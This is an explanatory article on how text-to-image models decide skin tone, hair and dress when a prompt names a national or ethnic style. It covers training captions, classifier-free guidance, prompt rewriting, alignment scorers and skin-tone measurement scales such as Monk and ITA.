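# How AI image generators assign skin tone and hair when asked for a national or ethnic style

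## What a request for a national style asks for

When a written description names a country, an AI image generator must also determine what the people in the picture look like. In an early public case, BuzzFeed published 195 pictures of Barbie dolls in July 2023, one per country, made with the generator Midjourney. The news outlet Rest of World reported in October 2023 that the dolls for Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines had blonde hair, and that several of the Asian dolls had light skin. Koh (2023), in *A list of AI-generated Barbies from 'every country' gets blasted on Twitter*, also pointed out a blonde doll for Tajikistan. BuzzFeed had warned above the list that the pictures "reveal biases and stereotypes that currently exist within AI models", and it later took the article down.

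The dolls are more than three years old, so they don't show what current models draw. They were weak evidence even when they were new. Barbie has a distinctive look, and her best-known version is blonde, so the word "Barbie" may have influenced the Thai doll's hair more than the word "Thailand" did. For some countries, critics disagreed about what a correct picture would look like. Middle East Eye reported in *Barbie* (2023) that the Egyptian doll set off an argument about its skin colour, in which some Egyptians defended the picture. BuzzFeed's project also concerned figures *from* a country. Asking for a picture in that country's style is a different request, though the two are easy to confuse.

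### Three requests that sound alike

A prompt is the written instruction that a user gives to the model. "A Nigerian woman" is an example of a nationality prompt. It specifies where the depicted person comes from but not the style of the picture, so either a passport photograph or a watercolour would satisfy it.

In "A woman, in Nigerian style", "Nigerian" instead describes the target style, meaning the national, ethnic or regional manner of picture-making that the user wants, and the woman could be anyone. Both prompts go to a text-to-image model, which produces a new picture from the description, and they differ by only a few words.

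The request to convert an existing picture goes to an image editor, a model that changes a picture according to a written instruction. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias in openly available image models, used the prompt "Transform this image into the {CountryAdj} style", with a different country's adjective each time. The aim was to restyle the whole scene while keeping the subject's identity and pose. The editor can leave the woman's skin and hair as they are in the original picture, while a model that starts from scratch has to generate them.

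Users do not always know which of these they have asked for. In a conversation that already contains a picture, some of OpenAI's models automatically select whether to make a new image or edit the old one, unless the developer specifies one. A request such as "now in Nigerian style" can therefore lead to either a new image or an edit.

Court art from Benin, a kingdom in what is now Nigeria, shows that a style doesn't determine who is depicted. In the sixteenth century, more than 800 cast metal plaques covered the pillars of the king's audience hall. One of these, which the Museum of Fine Arts, Boston, lists as *Relief plaque showing a Portuguese*, dates from about 1530 to 1570 and depicts a man with a staff and a sword. Few objects have a better claim to the label "Nigerian style", although the man is Portuguese. The artist marked him as a foreigner with a large, sharp-ridged nose, long hair,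 a beard and his clothes, but not with skin colour, since the whole plaque is copper alloy.

When a model responds to "in Nigerian style" by drawing a Nigerian woman, her nationality comes from the model, not the prompt. For a single picture that seems fair, since most people in Nigerian art are presumably Nigerian and some users surely want Nigerian people. But a user who wanted only the style has no reason to expect Nigerian people every time.

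*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) treats this as a general problem with turning text into pictures, because the two convey meaning differently. A sentence can leave out a woman's hair colour, but a colour portrait of a bareheaded woman has to show one. A model's default is whatever it shows for a feature that the prompt leaves open. The paper discusses two ways to keep such a feature open, which are to produce a picture that is itself ambiguous or a set of pictures that differ from each other. A silhouette would be an example of the first, and four women with four complexions an example of the second.

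Users of these systems routinely leave details to defaults, and developers write about this openly. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* gives a sample prompt for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating in a stadium, and notes that the prompt leaves the trophy, uniforms and lettering "up to the model". The guide does not mention that the prompt also leaves the players' skin and hair up to the model.

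### What a country's name leaves open

Nationality is membership of a state. Ethnicity is membership of a group whose members share ancestry, language or custom, and usually a name for themselves. Race is a coarser grouping of people by ancestry and appearance. Societies define racial categories differently, so a person's category can change when they move country. Skin tone is just a colour. A woman can hold a Swedish passport, consider herself Yoruba, tick "Black" on an American form, and have the same skin tone as many people who tick something else.

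Rest of World counted more than 300 ethnic groups and more than 500 languages in Nigeria. Clothing and hair often depend more on ethnic group than on nationality. Traditional Tiv dress has black and white stripes, a red cap has a special meaning among the Igbo, and Yoruba women have a particular way of tying their hair. Skin tone also varies across the country. "Nigerian" therefore describes a person only loosely. It is also a loose description of a style, because it doesn't specify whose pictures the model should follow.

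A country's name still makes some appearances more likely than others, though it doesn't determine what any single picture should show. *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* (AlgorithmWatch, 2023) tested three generators with prompts for a Ghanaian doctor and a child in an Oslo hospital. The article acknowledged that not all doctors from Ghana are dark-skinned and not all children in Oslo are light-skinned, but said one would expect at least one blond child across 16 pictures per generator. Because one picture rarely proves anything here, researchers look at many pictures from the same prompt.

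Researchers use country names to represent cultures because the names are convenient. *Exposing Blindspots* did this with six countries, but acknowledged that national labels hide minorities, regional differences and diaspora communities, which is a serious problem for places like China and the United States.

A generated figure has no nationality, ancestry or self-identified ethnicity, only an appearance. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the term *perceived* skin tone, and it treats bias in skin tone separately from bias about places and cultures. Only six of the 36 papers it reviews deal with places and cultures, and most of the work on skin tone examines how it varies by occupation. The effect of naming a country on skin tone falls between these two areas of research.

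### Stereotype and shorthand

A stereotype is a simplified idea of a group that people apply to its individual members. Cultural shorthand is a visible sign, such as a hat, hairstyle or complexion, that lets viewers quickly recognize where a figure comes from. Shorthand relies on stereotypes because it only works if viewers already connect the sign with the place. It can be harmless in one drawing, but if every drawing of a country's people uses the same sign, viewers have little information about them beyond the stereotype.

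Illustrators have a practical reason for using stereotypes. A figure in a comic panel may be a few centimetres tall, with dots for eyes and no room for an explanation. Hair, skin and dress are the largest areas of colour and outline on a figure, so they stay recognisable when the drawing is too simple to show facial detail. Art Crime Archive's *Stereotypes in Comics* quotes the American cartoonist Will Eisner calling the stereotype an "accursed necessity" of comics. Eisner's own work shows the harm stereotypes can do, as in his character Ebony, a short man with a comic dialect and features that resembled blackface.

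The habit is old and not especially European. Benin's artists always gave the Portuguese European dress, long hair, flowing beards and moustaches, according to Brooklyn Museum's *Plaque (Ama)*. The Met's *Plaque with Portuguese Traders and Manillas* shows the same sort of figure with brass manillas, which served as money, because the Edo people of Benin associated the Portuguese with wealth. Barbie also had national versions before AI image generators. Mattel has sold its own "Dolls of the World" since 1980, as Koh pointed out, and its Mexican doll caused a row in 2013 with a ruffled pink dress, a pet chihuahua and a passport.

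Image generators mostly change how often a stereotype is repeated. An illustrator chooses a visual sign of nationality or ethnicity for one figure and can decide against it. The illustrator Iñigo Maestro told AlgorithmWatch that artists can fight a cliché by creating characters who defy it, and that a finished drawing may look nothing like its references. A model applies what it has learned to whatever users type, and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, told Rest of World that even a stereotype that insults no one reduces the diversity on show.

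### From words to a picture

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures. During training, developers adjust the numerical settings of a neural network until it can produce pictures that fit the words. LAION-5B, a collection taken from the web, holds almost 6 billion image-text pairs, but a good model can be trained on far fewer. In *Boogu-Image-0.1*, the Boogu Team at Huawei (2026) trained an openly available system on about 209 million distinct images. The team stresses that captions limit what a model can learn, so a model has little chance of learning to control a feature that no caption describes, and no prompt can make up for that later.

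Before an image is generated, a language model often expands the user's request without showing the user the result. This is called prompt rewriting. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, a request for a tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf" was rewritten to put the scarf on the otter, describe both animals as "cute and friendly" and call the style "heartwarming", none of which the user had specified. The Boogu Team defends rewriting because the image model would otherwise fill such gaps arbitrarily, but warns that rewriters that expand every prompt can depart from what the user meant. A rewriter that adds details about a person can determine their skin tone and hair before the image model starts.

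A text encoder then converts the prompt into lists of numbers that the rest of the system can use. The Boogu Team compares the encoder to a sensor because later stages cannot recover information that it loses. Encoders can also be sensitive to wording. When the team prompted its model in Chinese for a dragon and a phoenix in paper-cut style, adding the word for "and" to a fixed four-character idiom changed the picture markedly, though the meaning stayed the same. Such a system may therefore treat "a Nigerian woman" and "a woman, in Nigerian style" differently, but it may not distinguish them as clearly as a careful reader would.

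Image generators usually use a diffusion model, the kind behind Midjourney, which starts with random values and refines them in repeated steps into a structured image, as *UniCanvas* (2026) describes. The encoded prompt guides the changes at each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture, but a hundred women generated from one prompt can still look like sisters, or they can look quite different from each other. How much they vary depends partly on guidance, a setting that pushes the output towards what is distinctive of the prompt and reduces variety.

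*Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) sorts models that both interpret and generate images into diffusion models, autoregressive models, which build a picture one piece at a time, and hybrids of the two. OpenAI has described the image generator in its GPT-4o model as autoregressive, according to Heise's *Image generator from GPT-4o*. The distinction probably matters less for skin and hair than it might seem, because diffusion and autoregressive models both learn from existing pictures and text, and both have to fill in what the prompt leaves out.

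An image editor can be the same system as an image generator, with one more input. *Boogu-Image-0.1* switches from generating to editing when it receives a reference picture. The encoder receives a thumbnail of the picture along with the instruction, and the diffusion part receives a larger version in compressed form, along with fresh noise. The network then makes a new picture using the old one as a guide. It redraws the person along with everything else, and how closely the new face matches the old one depends on the model and the instruction.

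OpenAI's guide advises users who need part of a picture to stay identical down to the pixel to paste the edited portion back into the original. For other edits, it recommends a prompt that states what to change and lists what to keep. Its example prompt for changing a woman's clothes lists her face, skin tone and hairstyle among the things to keep. The prompt "Transform this image into the Nigerian style" doesn't list any features to keep.

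## How a style word comes to decide skin and hair

A text-to-image model learns what Nigerian painting and Nigerian people look like from the same captioned pictures. The captions don't indicate which parts of a picture the word "Nigerian" describes.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned pictures and adjusting the network until it predicts that noise well from the noisy picture and its caption. Where the noise hides a face, the network's error is lower on average if it predicts the kind of face that usually goes with the caption. If most pictures captioned "Swedish" show fair-haired people, predicting fair hair lowers the error for "a Swedish woman". It also lowers the error for "a woman, in Swedish style", unless the training set has enough Swedish-style pictures of people without fair hair. The Benin plaque of a Portuguese man shows one people in another's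 style, but such pictures are presumably rare.

### The captions behind a country's name

Captions name some countries far more often than others. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three large English-language collections used to train image models in *Where Do Images Come From?* They chose 20 common subjects, such as houses, beaches and wedding dresses, and used a language model to identify the country in each caption that mentioned a place. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada made up 48% of those captions, while all of Africa made up 3.8% and all of South America 1.8%. These collections therefore contain few examples of what "Nigerian" could mean, so each example matters more to a model trained on them.

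More than half of the captions named no place. The share varied by subject. In the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, 83% of kitchen captions named no place, but only 20% of flag captions. People seem to mention a country when they think it matters to the picture, so pictures captioned with a country's name probably lean towards what looks typical of it. Norway, for example, appears more often than Mexico in the collection, but its pictures are less varied, and most of them show mountains, scenic views and bridges.

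The mix of countries also depends on the language of the captions. South America's share rises from 1.8% in English captions to 26.4% in Spanish ones, and Japan is the most frequent country in Japanese captions. Pictures captioned "Mexican" in an English-language collection may therefore reflect how outsiders see Mexico more than how Mexicans see it.

To test how such data affects a model's output, Basu and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early openly available diffusion model, generate 250 pictures for each subject and country from prompts like "photo of a car in India". The real pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. Most of the generated pictures looked fairly realistic, but together they covered almost none of the real pictures' range. For instance, the generated Indian cars looked old and battered, while the real pictures showed all sorts of cars. The prompts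 named a place, so the study did not test nationality prompts or target styles. It also did not look at faces.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify the perceived race or ethnicity of nearly 200 million figures in an older collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. The software classified about 28% of the figures as White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. It had too little information to classify more than half of them.

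The researchers also had a model describe each figure, then looked for topics that occurred with one group more often than chance would predict. "Anime/comics" was among the leading topics for both men and women perceived as East Asian, which directly links a drawing style to the apparent ethnicity of the people drawn. For figures perceived as South Asian, the leading topics included Bollywood and Indian religions. The topics for White figures were often generic, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which the researchers took as a sign that the collection presents White people as the norm.

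The anime result may be circular. To train their labelling software, Girrbach and colleagues began with pictures whose captions contained words linked to each group, including names of countries, and kept those on which three other models agreed. Software trained that way may label a manga heroine East Asian because she is drawn as manga. The count would then partly reflect the confusion of style with people that it is meant to detect.

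The evidence that associations in the data carry over to generated images is clearer for gender than for race. For more than 2,000 words describing kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers compared the share of women in pictures captioned with the word and in pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from it. In a linear fit, the share in the captioned pictures explained about 64% of the variation in the share in the generated ones. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not White. The study did not show that skin and hair follow the same pattern as gender, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

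### What guidance does to a learned association

A model that has learned that 80% of pictures in some style show dark hair will usually draw dark hair more than 80% of the time, because of a technique called guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the version that most diffusion models now use. During training, developers omit some captions at random, so that one network learns to predict both with and without a prompt. When a user asks for a picture, the network makes both predictions at every step. The system subtracts the prediction made without the prompt from the one made with it, multiplies the difference by a number w, and adds the result to the prediction made without the prompt. Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and higher values overshoot it.

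An idealised formula describes the result:

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x) [p(x|c) / p(x)]^w

Here x is a picture, c is the prompt, p(x) is the probability of the picture without a prompt, and p(x|c) is its probability given the prompt. The fraction shows how much more likely the prompt makes the picture, and guidance raises it to the power w. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. Definitions of w vary between papers. In Ho and Salimans it is one lower, so w = 3 here is w = 2 there.

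Suppose pictures vary only in hair colour, and dark hair appears in 50% of all pictures but 80% of those with a certain style word. The fraction is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dark hair and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for other hair. With w = 3, dark hair gets a weight of 0.5 × 1.6³ = 2.048 and other hair gets 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.032. Dark hair's share is now 2.048/2.080, or about 98%, so guidance has cut the share of pictures with other hair from one in five to fewer than one in sixty.

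The table applies the same calculation to two more features. All the percentages in the first two columns are invented.

| Feature | All pictures | With the style word (w = 1) | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Braids | 5% | 30% | 78% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Light skin | 80% | 60% | 36% | 17% | 3% |

Guidance amplifies whatever is more common in the style's pictures than in pictures generally, whether or not most of the style's pictures have it. Braids appear in fewer than a third of the style's pictures, but they are so much rarer elsewhere that guidance makes them nearly universal. In the same pictures, 60% of people have light skin, but light skin is even more common in pictures generally, so guidance reduces the share to 17%. The result therefore also depends on who appears in the rest of the pictures.

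Girrbach and colleagues found their leading topics by comparing how often a group and a topic occur together with how often they would by chance. This is the same kind of ratio as the fraction in the formula. Guidance should therefore most strengthen associations like the one between anime and East Asian faces, assuming the model has learned them.

Skin tone comes in degrees, so guidance can also move the average. In the idealised case where the tones in both sets of pictures follow bell curves of equal width, the formula multiplies the distance between the two averages by w. If all training pictures average 4 on a ten-step skin tone scale and those with the style word average 6, guidance with w = 3 exaggerates this modest difference and moves the average to 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, the end of the scale.

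### Guidance in real systems

Those percentages are not forecasts. Ho and Salimans described the pictures as only approximate samples from the distribution they aimed at. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents the formula as an idealised reading that holds locally, at a single stage of the process. Guidance combines two predictions about a picture that is still noisy, which gives different intermediate steps from applying the formula to finished pictures and then adding noise. *What does guidance do?* (2024) discusses a simple example, due to Bradley and Nakkiran, in which guidance provably produces the wrong distribution.

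In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how guidance changes the output in a simplified case. In this case, the pictures that fit a prompt fall into several clusters, while pictures made without a prompt form one broad cloud. Guidance moves each cluster further from the centre of the cloud, which exaggerates the cluster's distinctive features. It also concentrates the output around a single picture, the one the model would produce if its starting noise were zero everywhere. This concentration has a limit, so some variety remains. The researchers also found both effects in large pretrained image models.

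In images of people, the first effect would exaggerate the features associated with a style word. The second would add to homogenisation, meaning that the generated members of a group vary less than its real members.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured how the people in the pictures change with guidance. They used prompts such as "A photo of the face of a/an {occupation}" for 33 occupations, with five guidance settings per model. In a version of FLUX.2, an openly available model from Black Forest Labs, the share of women differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the settings that gave the fewest and the most. The corresponding figure for race, tested in Stable Diffusion 3 with four racial groups, was 20.2 points. The default settings were 4.0 for FLUX.2 and 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3,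 both well above w = 1.

Their most useful result for style words concerns the pictures made without a prompt, which leaned towards women in both models. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance therefore tended to lower the share of women when it started below about 63%, even if women were the majority. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, this threshold dropped to 50%. The formula predicts this, because guidance exaggerates the difference from the unprompted baseline, which the researchers had changed.

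By analogy, a model that mostly draws light-skinned people when the prompt is empty would darken the people in a Nigerian or Indian style more than the training pictures justify. This has not been shown for skin, and the prompts named occupations, so they don't test nationality or style. A direct test would use Rahman and colleagues' audit method, which holds the prompt and the starting noise fixed and changes only w, but with a style word in the prompt.

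Guidance is not limited to diffusion models. Pfrommer and colleagues note that other kinds of image and text generators have adopted similar methods.

### Hair, clothes and weather

A user can try to override this by stating the skin tone. *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) tested how well that works on three openly available models: two from the Stable Diffusion family (SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo) and FLUX.1-dev, a predecessor of FLUX.2. Each prompt named one of six skin tones, from "pale" to "dark", while the hairstyle, clothing, lighting, background and camera distance varied. ChatGPT wrote 50 prompts for each combination of skin tone and gender, and each model drew two pictures per prompt, for a total of 200 pictures per skin tone per model and 3,600 overall. Six annotators from different ethnic backgrounds labeled the pictures, and a label counted only if at least four agreed.

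The models drew the requested tone in only 56% to 61% of cases. SDXL had trouble with dark skin and FLUX.1-dev with the lighter tones. The errors also varied with other words in the prompt. FLUX.1-dev tended to draw deeper skin when the prompt mentioned braided hair, even if "pale" was the only skin tone given. Requests for pale skin succeeded in 33 of 40 cases when the prompt mentioned snow or night, against 49 of 200 overall. The 40 pictures appear to be part of the 200, in which case only 16 of the other 160, or 10%, came out pale.

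Lu attributes both patterns to the training pictures, saying that people with braids more often have deeper skin in them and pale people more often appear in cold places. This is plausible, and the same mechanism links a style to its people, but Lu did not count how often these combinations occur in the training pictures. Fine-tuning SDXL on the TrueSkin pictures raised its accuracy from 61.1% to 64.8%, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

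The result for braids is also weaker than the result for snow. Lu gives no rate for it. The prompt in the published example asks for a pale woman with braids, metallic beads and a bold patterned dress, standing on a pier, so the beads or the dress may have darkened her skin as much as the braids did. Snow and moonlight raise a different problem, because they change how skin looks in any picture. The annotators tried to judge the skin tone underneath the lighting, which is hard even with a photograph and may have no right answer for a generated figure.

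Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method. They took a small model trained on celebrity faces and used a separate classifier to steer it towards blond hair. As they increased the guidance, the share of women in the pictures varied by 39 percentage points, compared with 21 when they steered towards smiling. Steering towards blond hair also affected gender because most of the blond celebrities in the training set were women.

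These experiments don't use style words, but they suggest how a style word could affect skin tone even without a direct association between the two. Asking for a Nigerian style may add braids, head wraps and printed cloth, and asking for a Nordic one may add snow. Each of these details can then shift the skin tone. Writing "pale skin" or "dark skin" into the prompt is one more influence, and the TrueSkin results show that the others often override it.

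### What rewriting adds

Prompt rewriting can also add such details. Alsudais (2025) examined this in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, as part of a study of nationality prompts. Alsudais asked two commercial models, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also known as Nano Banana Pro), for pictures of people from 206 countries cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing football in a park or working on a laptop. Each model made one picture per country and activity, for a total of 2,060.

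Alsudais labelled each picture by hand according to whether anyone in it wore clothes that looked traditional, and did not label skin or hair. The study can therefore show one way a country's name adds unrequested details to a person, but it does not measure how much the name affects skin and hair.

Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the pictures (31.1% for DALL-E 3 and 25.7% for Gemini). The rate was 70.4% for countries in the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. It was also higher for poorer countries, at 53.3% for those in the World Bank's low-income group, although region was the stronger predictor. Traditional dress appeared in 44.7% of the cooking pictures but only 12.1% of the laptop pictures. In 15.9% of the jogging and football pictures, someone wore clothes unsuited to the sport, such as a suit or a traditional costume.

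One picture per combination is weak evidence about any single country. To check the result for one country that had scored badly, Alsudais generated five more football pictures with each model, and nine of the ten again showed clothes that were both traditional and impractical. The regional totals are more reliable because they are based on far more pictures.

OpenAI's interface returned the rewritten prompts for DALL-E 3, so Alsudais could compare them with the originals. A request for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal became "a Middle-Eastern couple, wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire", preparing a traditional dish in a kitchen with geometric patterns. Across all five activities, the rewriter had added "traditional" to 50.3% of the prompts that produced pictures with traditional dress, compared with 16.6% of those that produced the other pictures.

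That gap overstates the word's effect on clothes. The rewriter added "traditional" to 88.5% of cooking prompts and 31.5% of coffee prompts, but to only 1% of laptop prompts, and in a cooking prompt the word may refer to the food. Cooking and coffee also had the most traditional dress, so pooling the activities would produce a gap even if the word had no effect within any of them. A rough calculation, which applies each activity's rate of traditional dress across both models to DALL-E 3, puts that gap at about 39% with the word against 22% without it. The observed gap is wider, so the mix of activities probably doesn't explain all of it, but it may explain a good part.

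Even then, a correlation wouldn't establish the cause. The rewriter might add "traditional" for the same countries whose people the image model would have shown in traditional dress anyway. Gemini's interface did not return any rewritten prompts, so its results don't show which step was responsible either. Giving the same image model both the original and the rewritten prompt, then comparing the people in the images, would separate the two steps.

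Other inserted words may affect skin and hair more than "traditional" does. In every activity, the rewritten prompts described people's race or ethnicity with words such as "African", "Caucasian", "Hispanic" and "Asian", although the original prompts had named only a country. "Diverse" was the most common addition, and developers also use rewriting deliberately to vary the people shown. These prompts used the country's name to give people's nationality, so the results don't show whether a rewriter does the same when the name describes only the style.

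### Scores that favour the expected look

Developers often check pictures with an automatic alignment score, a number that measures how well a picture fits a text. Alsudais tested three scorers. Two of them, CLIP and an open version of Google's ALIGN, convert the text and the picture into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. The third was GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model that Alsudais instructed to give a score.

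All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, although no prompt asked for it. To isolate the effect of the country's name, Alsudais also scored the pictures against shorter captions with and without the name, such as "A group of people from [country] jogging" and "A group of people jogging". The table shows the difference in scores between pictures with and without traditional dress, in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Positive numbers mean that traditional dress scored higher.

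| Scorer | Original prompt | Short caption with country | Short caption without country |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| ALIGN | 0.61 | 0.26 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.14 |

Removing the country's name halved the difference for CLIP and reversed it for the other two scorers. The scorers apparently treat traditional clothes as evidence that people come from the named country, even when the clothes don't suit the activity. However, with the original prompts, none of the three scorers showed a clear difference for the laptop pictures, and only ALIGN showed one for the football pictures.

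A score computed after a picture is finished can't change that picture, but it can influence what users see later if developers use it to choose between candidates, compare versions of a model or select training data. The makers of LAION-400M, for example, kept only pairs whose text and picture matched, as Girrbach and colleagues note. A filter with the same bias as these scorers would discard more pictures of Omanis in tracksuits than of Omanis in robes, and the next model would learn a stronger association between Oman and robes. The same could happen with skin and hair, but Alsudais did not test those.

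The comparison also has a weakness, because the pictures with traditional dress came disproportionately from the Middle East and South Asia, so the two groups differ in country as well as in clothing. The scorers may match a picture to "Oman" more easily than to "Belgium", whatever the people are wearing. Scoring two pictures of people from the same country, one in traditional dress and one in ordinary clothes, would remove the difference in country.

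## Measuring skin tone and hair in photographs and drawings

The effect of a style word shows up only across many pictures, so researchers have to turn skin and hair into numbers or categories. Most of their tools come from medicine and work on photographs. They work poorly on drawings, because an illustrator can make a face ochre, grey or blue without implying anything about the person's skin.

### Rating skin tone by eye

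The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, from type I, for people who always burn in the sun, to type VI, for the darkest skin. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, the scale's developers introduced it in 1975 to set the first dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients with "white skin". They asked patients how their skin reacted to the sun and did not consider its colour. Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, came later.

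A Fitzpatrick type depends partly on whether a person's skin burns in the sun, which a coder cannot tell from a picture. Arun Vemury, who directed a biometrics centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, made this objection in a presentation on the FDA's website. He argued that a six-step rating of an image is a different measure from a Fitzpatrick type and that using the same name confuses the two. In studies of generated images, "Fitzpatrick type III" usually means only the third-lightest of six colours.

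The Monk scale was designed to describe skin colour and has ten steps, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Harvard (2022) reports that the sociologist Ellis Monk based it on fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, and stopped at ten steps because more would make pictures harder to label. *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive* surveyed 2,214 people in the United States and found that they considered the Monk scale more inclusive than the Fitzpatrick scale.

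Even the ten steps of the Monk scale are hard to tell apart. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, had extra annotators label 1,000 people whom an expert had already labelled on that scale. Annotators chose the same step only 38.8% of the time, but were within one step of each other 88% of the time. That is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of pictures, provided that errors towards lighter and darker steps roughly cancel out.

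Errors that all go in the same direction are worse than random ones, because adding more pictures doesn't remove them. Matias and colleagues warn that a person at step 10 can look like step 3 under intense light. Coders can also differ about what they are rating. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to rate the skin as it looked in the image, while some dermatologists tried to infer the tone of skin that clothing had shielded from the sun.

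Researchers can check skin tone ratings of real people by measuring their skin. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, 2024) compared ratings on both scales with readings from a colorimeter, an instrument that measures colour. A new scale built from such readings gave more consistent and accurate ratings than either. Coders can't take these readings from a generated woman, and because she usually appears in only one picture, they can't see her in different light either. It makes sense for coders to rate the visible colour and record odd lighting separately. They can also give a range, as in *FACET* (2023), a collection of labelled photographs for which three annotators each chose all the Monk steps they thought fitted the person.

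### The individual typology angle

Software can skip the rating and calculate a number from the pixels. The usual choice is the individual typology angle, or ITA, which uses a colour system called CIELAB. In this system, L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The value a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The formula is

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

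and the factor 180/π converts the result to degrees. Lighter skin gives a higher angle. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of patients in England, uses the standard categories: very light from 55°, light from 41°, intermediate from 28°, tan from 10°, brown from −30°, and dark below that.

Someone measuring skin tone from a picture doesn't control the light, unlike a doctor who holds an instrument against a patient's hand. The table shows the formula's results for some invented faces.

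| Face | L* | b* | ITA | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light face in neutral colours | 65 | 15 | 45° | Light |
| The same face under an ochre wash | 55 | 30 | 9° | Brown |
| Dark face in neutral colours | 35 | 15 | −45° | Dark |
| The same dark face, only yellower | 35 | 30 | −27° | Brown |
| Grey pencil drawing on cream paper | 55 | 1 | 79° | Very light |
| Slightly darker pencil drawing | 45 | 1 | −79° | Dark |
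| Pale blue face | 65 | −15 | −45° | Dark |

The ochre wash moves the light face down three categories, from "light" to "brown", although the artist has drawn the same woman. If a model paints its Nigerian-style pictures in warm earth colours, their ITA readings will be darker even when the people are the same. The result is also close to a boundary, since a b* of 28 instead of 30 would put the angle just over 10° and the face in the "tan" category. *TrustSkin* (2025) raises this problem for photographs, where small changes in light or noise can move a face across a boundary.

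Extra yellow pulls every face's angle towards 0°, so light faces measure darker but the dark face in the table measures lighter. Doubling b* for both faces while keeping their lightness the same would shrink the gap between them from 90 degrees to 53. A yellowish palette could therefore be mistaken for homogenisation, even if the people were as varied as before.

The results in the last three rows are worse. Two pencil drawings that look almost alike fall into opposite extreme categories because their lightness values are on either side of 50, and the pale blue face counts as dark because its b* is negative. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) describes ITA as "defined for any colour, but only meaningful for skin". Lighting can also badly distort ITA. In Lu's TrueSkin collection, which mixes real and generated images with deliberately varied lighting,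 ITA matched the human label only about a quarter of the time.

ITA also leaves out redness, since a* isn't in the formula. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, propose reporting lightness and hue separately, with hue as the angle arctan(b*/a*). For the woman in the first two rows, lightness falls by 10 points, and if a* is 12 in both pictures, her hue angle rises from 51° to 68°. These numbers can't show whether the paint or the person changed, but a large shift towards yellow is a reason to suspect the paint.

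### People with no stated origin

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) is the most careful recent measurement of skin tone in generated pictures. It tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200. The prompts specified no nationality or national style, so the results describe the models' defaults.

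Balestri used software to correct the colours before measuring them. It evened out the contrast, then took the brightest pixels outside the face as white and adjusted the whole picture to match. It masked out the eyes, eyebrows, lips and nostrils, grouped the remaining skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour, and averaged the largest clusters so that glare and deep shadow counted for less. It then matched this average to the nearest colour on the Monk scale, the Fitzpatrick scale and PERLA, an eleven-step scale on which higher numbers are lighter.

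A separate face-analysis program classified 96.4% of the people as white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT). It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian, and 38 of GPT's as Black and six as Asian.

Skin tone varied more than those labels suggest. For every prompt, about 90% or more of the people in GPT's images matched Fitzpatrick types I and II. Gemini's pictures of "a person" mostly matched type III and averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale, near the middle, yet the program still classified almost all of Gemini's people as white. Counting only races would have missed the difference between the two models, and measuring only tone might have overestimated Gemini's variety. *FACET* warns against using skin tone as a stand-in for race, and these results show that using race as a stand-in for skin tone is just as risky.

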